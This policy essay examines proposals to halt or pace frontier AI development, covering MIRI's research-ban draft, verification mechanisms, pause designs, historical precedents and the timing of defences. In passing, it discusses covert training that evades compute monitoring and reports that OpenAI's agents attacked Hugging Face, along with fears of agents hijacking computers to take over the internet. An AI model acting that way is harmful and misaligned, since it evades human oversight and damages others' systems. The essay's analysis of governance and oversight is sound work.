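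The draft restricts work on better ways of training general-purpose AI, and on training methods that would work outside monitored sites. It would also slow the fall in hardware costs by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them. Research on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. A technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

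Developers training models with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the training code would then have reason to suspect that somebody had done forbidden research.

If progress were steady, the coalition could at least see that its limits were becoming too loose, but it might get no warning of a sudden advance. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. If somebody made a similar discovery during a halt, the coalition might have little time to react.

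### How much a research ban could slow progress

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a ban to reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave a field in which researchers could go to prison. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

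If progress continues at a share *s* of its former pace, the limit needed after *t* years becomes *L*₀ / *r*ˢᵗ. The table shows how much this slowdown would help. The last two columns give the time until a run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week, matches what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces now.

| Pace of progress | Limit needed after 3 years, *r* = 3 | Limit needed after 3 years, *r* = 20 | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough, *r* = 3 | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough, *r* = 20 |
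|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| One third | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²² | 13 | 4.6 |
| One tenth | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 42 | 15 |

Without a research ban, the chip rules would stop working within a few years at either rate. A ban that slowed progress tenfold could keep them working for decades at the slower rate and for about fifteen years at the faster one.

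However, cutting effort to a tenth may not cut progress to a tenth, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. On the other hand, 20× a year is probably too high a rate to assume under a halt, because developers going past the frontier would have no leader to learn from.

The draft assumes that some progress will continue despite the ban. The coalition would therefore test models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to see how capable they have become, and adjust its limits accordingly. In an emergency, its director could lower a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either might be reluctant to restrict its own companies further.

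### Checking that research has stopped

Research is harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than 8 H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Under the draft, owners would not have to declare clusters that small, so the ban would depend more on monitoring people than chips.

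Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers testing whether a method improves frontier models need enough chips to risk being noticed. Few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands. Governments could keep in touch with many of them.

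Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying or supporting a ban. Eight target secret projects, and he gives whistleblowers the highest priority among these. He suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Investigators could also interview researchers, search buildings and run sting operations against people willing to join illegal projects.

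Twelve mechanisms cover organisations that declare themselves to the authorities because their staff could do forbidden research. Inspectors could work inside AI companies full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see the company's other secrets. Five more check what people do with declared chips, and the last three are meant to prevent the development or spread of research-capable AI systems, algorithms and data.

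Scher warns that some of these ideas are not ready to use and that others may turn out to be undesirable. Five of the 28 mechanisms would not verify anything in the usual sense. In one, leaders would publicly tell officials that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. Some mechanisms have a weak record elsewhere. Scientists have not established that lie detectors reliably screen staff, and no country has used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The paper does not estimate how often the mechanisms together would catch a violator or settle which research to ban. It lists tools for governments to develop, but it cannot show that they would hold progress to a tenth of its former pace.

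AI systems may be doing most AI research by the time an agreement begins. They are easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. Large models would also run on chips in inspected data centres.

MIRI's April 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* says that covert distributed training is a real challenge to chip-based limits and that regulators must plan to detect and prevent it.

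*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, discusses whether every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer enforce the rules. MIRI's estimates suggest that hidden chips become much harder to find somewhere below 1,000 H100-equivalents. A research ban would not change the breakdown point, but it would delay when dangerous training runs become small enough to fall below it.

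### Milder designs

Buterin's soft pause would restrict almost nothing until a crisis came. In his January 2025 essay he suggested fitting industrial AI chips with a secure component that lets them run only if three international bodies all sign an approval each week. One approval would cover every chip in the world, so nobody could exempt a favoured country or company. The three bodies would impose the temporary cut of 90 to 99 percent in computing power by withholding approval. Buterin left out consumer devices because he did not want to put kill switches in people's laptops.

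Falling costs are less of a problem for such a short pause. If methods improve 3× a year, they would take about two years to make up for a 90 percent cut and four years for a 99 percent cut. At 20× a year, they would take nine months and eighteen months. In practice it would probably take longer, because researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments. The main difficulty is that governments would have to get the component into chips years before they needed it, since chips without it would keep running. A soft pause also gives people only one or two years to prepare, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks learning to build superintelligence safely may take decades.

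The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer delay, in which American and Chinese government action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but does not claim to predict it. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries would declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world would stop training new models, probably under a system that allowed chips to be used only for running existing ones. Training would resume after long negotiations. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, describes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035. By 2040 the planners hope to be confident enough in some AI systems to hand control to them.

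The planners reject a permanent halt because they expect it to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. They also think a longer halt would give secret projects more time to succeed. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

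The two plans take nearly opposite approaches to publishing research. MIRI would ban the publication of important new methods, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then find out which research is frightening and stop doing it. But anyone could also use what the companies published.

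In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic thought researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. One of them added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Somebody might still make such a discovery under MIRI's ban, and the draft says little about how the two governments could trust each other afterwards.

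Another commenter suggested restricting the supply of chips instead, so that algorithms could keep improving but a shortage of computing power would slow AI development. They guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. It would avoid policing what researchers write but also restrict many harmless uses of AI.

### Costs, freedom and politics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly because they concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they reply that societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, as in the nuclear industry, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should justify the agreement. That reply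 persuades only people who think the chance is anywhere near 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, so better inspections would not persuade them.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the chance of a breakthrough in cheap training as a reason to build resilience instead of controls, while MIRI treats it as a reason to restrict research as well as chips. Restricting research makes the controls less vulnerable to such a breakthrough, but it also makes the intervention larger and harder to justify to anyone who doubts the danger.

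Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They propose to limit that risk with narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that without a halt, whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain unrivalled power, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. This argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who do not, the powers to police research are the more immediate danger. Over several decades, some governments would probably use those powers for other purposes.

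Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to the draft when it was written. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as concern grows. Even with greater concern, the countries would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites, a problem the blogger Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Washington may not accept a deal that lets China catch up, and Beijing may see one that preserves America's lead as containment. Friedman is criticising the 2040 plan, but MIRI admits that its own agreement would also give up America's lead.

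*New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the draft, also includes the complaint that the agreement has no exit plan. The draft does suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a record of solving safety problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods work. But the council would decide, so either superpower could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to lift them.

Scher and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem that new approaches to AI pose for enforcement. Inspection is practical because today's methods need thousands of chips. A different approach might need far fewer, so the draft would let the technical body restrict research on such approaches as well. But small teams with ordinary computers could pursue some of them, and inspectors would have no large data centre to look for.

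Delay makes every part of the plan harder. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as a strategic weapon may build secret data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop includes one on how states may lose the option to govern AI by waiting. The greatest change would come once an existing model can do much of the work of AI research, because inspectors would then have to check how people use models as well as whether they are training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Although writing code is only part of research, an agreement reached now might have to restrict the use of some existing models, which the 2025 draft was designed to leave alone.

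## What "inevitable" means, and what past restraint shows

Many people who call the spread of AI inevitable mean that competing states and companies will never choose to stop developing it. Inspection schemes like MIRI's don't address this objection, because they are useful only to governments that want to stop. Others mean that stopping the spread is technically impossible or would cost too much.

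Each claim needs its own evidence. The technical claim is about what is possible. The claim about choice is a forecast of what people will do, and it could be right even if stopping were technically easy. The claim about cost is a judgement that people should not stop even if they could. Proving only that a halt would cost too much shows that it would be a mistake, not that it cannot happen.

### The evidence for each claim

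The technical claim holds for published models, because nobody can recall the copies. It is much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet, because inspectors could probably find the chips that a frontier training run needs.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while they see no such bottleneck for AI because its core techniques are well known. They find a closer precedent in encryption software. The American government restricted its export, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, and court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions. Encryption software resembles a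 published model because anyone can copy it, but it is a poor guide to the next frontier model, which must be trained before anyone can copy it.

Restricting AI would mean forgoing some of its benefits and giving governments the powers to enforce the restrictions. Buterin thinks the harm from delaying technology and economic growth is hard to overstate. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about liberty. Governments had to build the nuclear regime only once, but new digital technologies keep arriving, and each could justify further control over what people build, publish and research.

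Past restraint has sometimes done great harm. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She lists the vaccines among many valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. The deaths did not make the ban impossible, although they may well have made it wrong.

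The claim about choice depends on what states and companies expect to gain by carrying on, and on what they expect their rivals to do.

### Cheating, and predictions that come true

Buterin calls standing still unstable because cheats get ahead. A country could cheat openly, or it could find a plausibly deniable way to carry on while claiming to comply. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, though not forever, and cites European food rules and nuclear non-proliferation.

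That concession considerably strengthens the case for a halt. The nuclear treaty took effect in 1970, and a halt that lasted as long would give researchers more than half a century to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Grace noticed that people tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. Buterin avoids that mistake, since he thinks even one or two years could be valuable.

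Advocates of a halt reply that predicting failure can cause it. Grace gave an early basis for this reply in a set of simple games. Two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds it and the world survives, the builder takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. If either builds it, both countries are destroyed with probability *p* and lose 10 units each. The table gives one country's expected result.

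| | The other country builds | The other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45 percent, building is the better choice whatever the other country does, and the game is an ordinary arms race. If *p* is above 90 percent, building is always worse. Between those values, each country does best by copying the other. In Grace's example, where *p* is 50 percent, each country can expect to lose 6 units if both build and nothing if both hold back.

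In that middle range, a country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When *p* is 50 percent, a country should build if it thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to build. If both think so, both build, and both forecasts come true. Either would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that human extinction is worse than ten times the cost of research. If destruction means losing 1,000 units instead of 10, which makes it a hundred times as bad as being conquered, then copying the other country is best whenever *p* is between about 1 and 90 percent. At a *p* of 10 percent, a country should build only if it is more than 92 percent sure that the other will. Someone who accepts that there is a real risk of extinction can therefore justify racing only if they are nearly certain that the rival will build,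 as they would be if they believed AI was inevitable.

The reply has two limits. First, a government that sees almost no danger will build regardless of what it expects others to do, so reassurance about its rivals won't stop it. Second, the more possible builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will build. If 25 developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of building, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one would. Falling training costs add possible builders every year, so the fear that somebody else will go first becomes more reasonable the longer a halt lasts, unless the halt also slows the research that makes training cheaper.

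Grace also questions whether countries need an elaborate agreement. If people come to believe that a technology would probably kill them, they have their own reasons not to build it. She also argues that if only the fear that China would carry on stops the United States from legislating, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

### Nuclear weapons, gene splicing and cloning

Past cases of restraint differ in whether the technology depended on a scarce material, how easily others could detect a violation, and how much a cheater stood to gain. The table includes encryption as a case where restraint failed.

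| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of violations | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Fairly high: large plants, detectable tests | Very large for a threatened state | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | None | Fairly high, because scientists publish | Small, mainly scientific credit | Short moratorium, then work under guidelines |
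| Human reproductive cloning | None, though it needs skilled staff and egg donors | Moderate | Small and slow to arrive | No confirmed birth |
| Encryption software, 1990s | None | Low | Large, and mostly legitimate | Government gave up |
| The next frontier AI model | Thousands of advanced chips | High for large data centres, low for research | Possibly decisive, if the builder can control the model | Undecided |

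#### Nuclear weapons

The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from August 2026, argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. There were five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified it, and four more have since acquired the bomb. Most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, and Japanese leaders openly discuss what role they might play in Japan's defence. The article credits American power with most of the restraint there has been, because allies who trusted the United States to defend them saw less need for a bomb.

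The number of nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence against the Non-Proliferation Treaty than it looks. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapons before it took effect. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but there are nine today.

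The Free Beacon is probably right that the treaty did not achieve this by itself. But American protection was also a policy, and it worked by reducing what an ally could gain from building a bomb. If so, states can choose restraint when somebody changes their incentives. That counts against the strongest version of the claim about choice.

The article also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools, since attacks are already common and nobody could promise to punish the attackers. Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a good argument against a ban on existing tools, but a halt would leave those tools in use.

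The nuclear precedent is also weaker than advocates of a halt might like. The treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it let five countries keep theirs, and they went on improving them. An AI halt would require the leaders to stop too, and they have the most to lose.

#### The Asilomar moratorium

In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that engineered microbes might escape from a laboratory. Researchers organised their own moratorium and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety guidelines. Grace notes that the guidelines prohibited certain experiments. Other work went ahead with safeguards.

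This pause had a clear way to end, so it is a better precedent for slowing AI development than for halting it for decades. An article on d/acc in Big Think cites the pause as evidence that researchers can "keep moving while building guardrails". Biologists also had little reason to ignore the moratorium, because they could gain credit for a result only by publishing it, which would have revealed the violation. But an AI company can profit from a better model without explaining how it made it.

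Big Think doubts that the approach would work now, because it relied on institutions that people trusted. In 2025, 17 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, compared with 73 percent in 1958. Low trust in government seems a stronger objection to government-run controls than to a moratorium that scientists organise themselves, which depends on scientists trusting one another.

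#### Human cloning

Cloning is the best counterexample to the idea that people always build whatever is possible and useful. It needs no rare material, yet Grace observes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, without explicitly agreeing to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

Grace thinks these technologies would make a country more competitive. But any advantage would take a generation to arrive, and a government could not be confident of getting it. A company with a better AI model can start selling it within weeks. Many people also find human cloning repugnant, while hundreds of millions already use AI and like it.

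No successful restraint has faced a temptation as large as frontier AI may present, except possibly the restraint on nuclear weapons, which was only partial. The size of the temptation depends on the danger. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one brings no advantage, and Grace would class it with the many useless machines that nobody makes. A government that expects to control one would see it as the largest prize in history. Evidence about the danger would therefore change the claim about choice more than another historical precedent would.

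### Calls to slow down in 2026

The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives some direct evidence about that claim. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories included Amodei, Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". So people building these systems want a way to slow down, though the letter did not ask anyone to do so yet.

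Three weeks later M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the frontier already seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race behind a safety car, except that no formal agreement kept anyone from overtaking. The apparent pause did not last. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* recorded.

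In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

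In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. None of these reasons is technical. The first concerns what states choose to do, the second what a halt would give up, and the third how dangerous AI is.

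Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, read "infeasible" as referring to a pause without China. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The same question is useful for anyone who calls a halt impossible, because it shows whether feasibility is their main objection. If it is, an agreement could in principle remove that objection.

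The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

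The delay is a small piece of evidence against the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its sale of shares. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

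In Grace's game, a pause that rivals cannot check does little to change their forecasts. Amodei proposes having independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised in September to do this. Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything that promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei also wants legislation, because he thinks only a law can make every company comply.

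Other leaders moved in the same direction. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News. A week earlier, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Pachocki had suggested using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so companies could compare it across models. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss much of the progress that comes from post-training.

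### What governments have agreed

Governments have gone less far than the companies' leaders. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said superintelligence, his name for AI, needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation on AI, but he has also urged countries to use open-source models and proposed a community for sharing them, which would speed up the spread of AI.

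The American and Chinese governments are at least talking. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act by itself in major military operations (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

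Neither agreement limits the training of stronger models. The military agreement fits Grace's point that countries easily avoid what none of them wants, since neither leader gains from a machine that could start a war without him. But both countries want stronger AI. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed those restrictions among the main unresolved disputes. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

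## What defences must achieve, and how soon

No agreement yet limits the training of stronger models, so people must rely on defences for now, even if they would prefer a halt. Step 6 of the argument is that societies can make those defences good enough in time. A defence is in time if it works before attackers get the capability it guards against, and good enough if it fails so rarely that people can bear the consequences.

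### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon give attackers a particular ability, and it ends when that ability becomes widely available. A defence arrives in time only if

*W* + *L* + *D* > *B*.

*W* is the warning time before any model reaches the capability, *L* is the lag before it spreads, and *D* is any further deliberate delay. *B* is the time it takes to build the defence, deploy it and get people to adopt it.

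Suppose testers foresee a capability three months before a model has it, open-weight models would match that model six months later, and publishers agree to wait another three months. The buffer is then a year, which is plenty of time to repair a flaw in one program but probably too little to replace old equipment in every hospital.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies and governments can delay wide availability with limited, targeted restrictions. She values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private because open equivalents follow only months or years later. Researchers can also forecast specific dangers earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a harmful task. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were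 close to doing so.

Sometimes there is no warning. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that advanced hacking skills emerge when developers train models to do software engineering, and they expect training for biological research to produce dangerous skills in the same way. They also fear that a company that found such skills might hesitate to tell the government if no rule required it, especially after officials abruptly shut down models that summer. If nobody notices a capability until after its release, *W* is negative.

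The lag also depends on who the attacker is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China either already has models with hacking skills comparable to the American frontier or will have them within a year. Defenders may therefore run out of time to prepare against a state while a criminal group is still waiting for an open model.

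### Building a defence and getting people to use it

Anthropic gave some companies early access to its Mythos model, and they used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for this, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

Even in software, a few weeks is enough only for an organisation that controls its own code. Everyone who uses the software has to test and install the repair, and a faulty one can do a lot of damage. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of an update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Its main concern is hospitals, water utilities and ports, which often have old systems and little money for security. Such organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap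 AI attacks could change that.

Ee and Kraprayoon divide the remaining work into three tasks. Governments have to decide which defenders need help first. Developers, security companies and the defenders then have to turn a general model into a tool that works in a hospital or a water plant. Somebody also has to get the tool to organisations that lack the staff to install it, perhaps by sending engineers to work there. The American health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

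AI shortens *B* only if it speeds up the slowest of these steps. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* concludes that Mythos and other new models found more flaws, faster, but that repairs did not speed up to match. To speed up adoption, Buterin proposes making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hijacks that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a financial reason to secure it.

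### The odds of finishing first

The timing condition treats each period as a known number, but in practice nobody knows exactly when attackers will succeed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the odds for a developer that gives a dangerous model to selected defenders and publishes it *τ* years later. The head start works only if a defender finishes deploying protection before the model's publication and before attackers get a similar model elsewhere. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate *μ* and attackers succeed at a constant rate *λ*, so their average times are 1/*μ* and 1/*λ* years. The chance that the defender finishes first is then

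*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The table applies this formula to a head start of one year.

| Defender's average time to deploy | Attackers need 3 months on average | Attackers need about 13 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 38% | 70% |
| 2 years | 11% | 26% |

In Commey's 11 percent case, postponing publication for ever would raise the defender's chance only to one in nine, because the attackers have another source. Deploying five times faster would raise it to 38 percent. Commey made up the inputs for illustration, and the model leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and repairs that don't work. It still shows that a deliberate delay helps little unless it also closes the attackers' other routes.

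Averages also don't show how long the slowest defenders take, and an attacker looking for any victim can target those. If many organisations deploy at the faster rate in the table, 8 percent of them are still unprotected after a year, and it takes 22 months for that share to fall to 1 percent. At the slower rate, reaching 1 percent takes more than nine years.

### How often a defence may fail

Suppose 100 people independently attempt an attack, and a defence leaves each of them a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

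| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 1% | Highest *p* that keeps this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | About 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 63% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 20,000 |

For many kinds of fraud, people accept defences that let 1 percent of attempts succeed. A bank can repay the victims and treat the loss as a cost of business. The total loss is roughly the number of successful frauds multiplied by the average loss, so a defence that halves the success rate also halves the total loss.

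One successful release of a contagious pathogen could cause a pandemic, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters most. If there are 100 attempts, cutting the success rate from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers that chance only from 87 percent to 63 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent requires a success rate of about 1 in 2,000. Even at that rate, 100 attempts every year would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success over twenty years.

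Real attempts are not independent. If a defence has one hidden flaw, it may stop everyone until somebody finds the flaw and then stop nobody, which makes a first success less likely but a run of successes more likely. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, as defenders do. The number of serious attempts is hard to know, and for mass killing it may be far below 100. These uncertainties affect how low a defence's failure rate must be, but it must still be much lower for pandemics than for fraud.

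How much failure people can bear also depends on where they live. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats releasing a model as too risky when it exposes a society to more harm than it can absorb. The same release could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country but not in a poorly prepared one, and a developer cannot confine published weights to the countries that are prepared.

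### Avoiding, stopping and repairing harm

No single barrier is likely to fail only once in 2,000 attempts, but several barriers together might. Bernardi and colleagues name three ways to intervene in the later steps of their chain from AI to harm. *Avoidance* discourages attempts, *defence* (in their narrower sense) makes them fail, and *remedy* limits the damage.

They illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails, and by letting only a few people see sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. It can prepare a remedy by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that buyers of stolen files cannot trust them.

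For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest agreements between countries on prosecuting attackers, AI tools that find and repair flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting a power grid. Their remedies for manipulated elections include holding the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

Avoidance and defence together can have a large effect. If 100 people would like to carry out an attack and avoidance stops 90 of them, ten attempts remain, and the defence needs to stop all but about 1 in 200. Two barriers that each stop 93 percent of attempts would achieve that if they fail independently. But an attacker skilled enough to get past one may well get past the other, so the two barriers would probably let more attempts through.

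Remedy can turn a catastrophe into a loss that people recover from, though it does not reduce the number of successful attacks. A society with good remedies can therefore accept more failures, but remedy is no help against a harm that leaves nobody able to respond. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could cause permanent damage if society fails to contain them even briefly.

By one definition, a society is resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while checking whether they work. An early warning can start the cycle before the danger arrives. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in securing infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

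The last stage is often the slowest. Many groups have to understand the danger, institutions need the money and skill to act, and countries sometimes have to act together. Societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were well known. If they adopted defences against AI as slowly, a buffer of months would be too short.

### MIRI's objection

Scher and colleagues call defensive technology and resilience "noble aims" but insufficient. They expect AI to make possible some technologies that are cheap to use for attack and nearly impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. They also expect danger from technologies that eventually favour defence. It may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but attackers will probably have capable AI before defenders finish. Superintelligence might also create dangers that nobody has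 prepared for, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

Their claim follows the same logic as the failure-rate calculation, but counts technologies instead of attempts. If AI made 20 new technologies possible and each had a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic and impossible to defend against, the chance of at least one such technology would be 88 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be 18 percent. Scher and colleagues give no such figures, so "overwhelmingly likely" is a judgement. The claim is most plausible for superintelligence, which could produce many new technologies quickly.

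The dangerous interval may also recur. Suppose AI provides one new dangerous capability each year, the buffer lasts one year and each defence takes two years. Each capability then leaves a one-year gap, and a new gap opens as the previous one closes, so people are never fully protected. With two new capabilities a year, two gaps are open at any time, and the same experts and officials may have to deal with both. A halt would let defenders close any remaining gaps, if defences are possible.

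#### The replies

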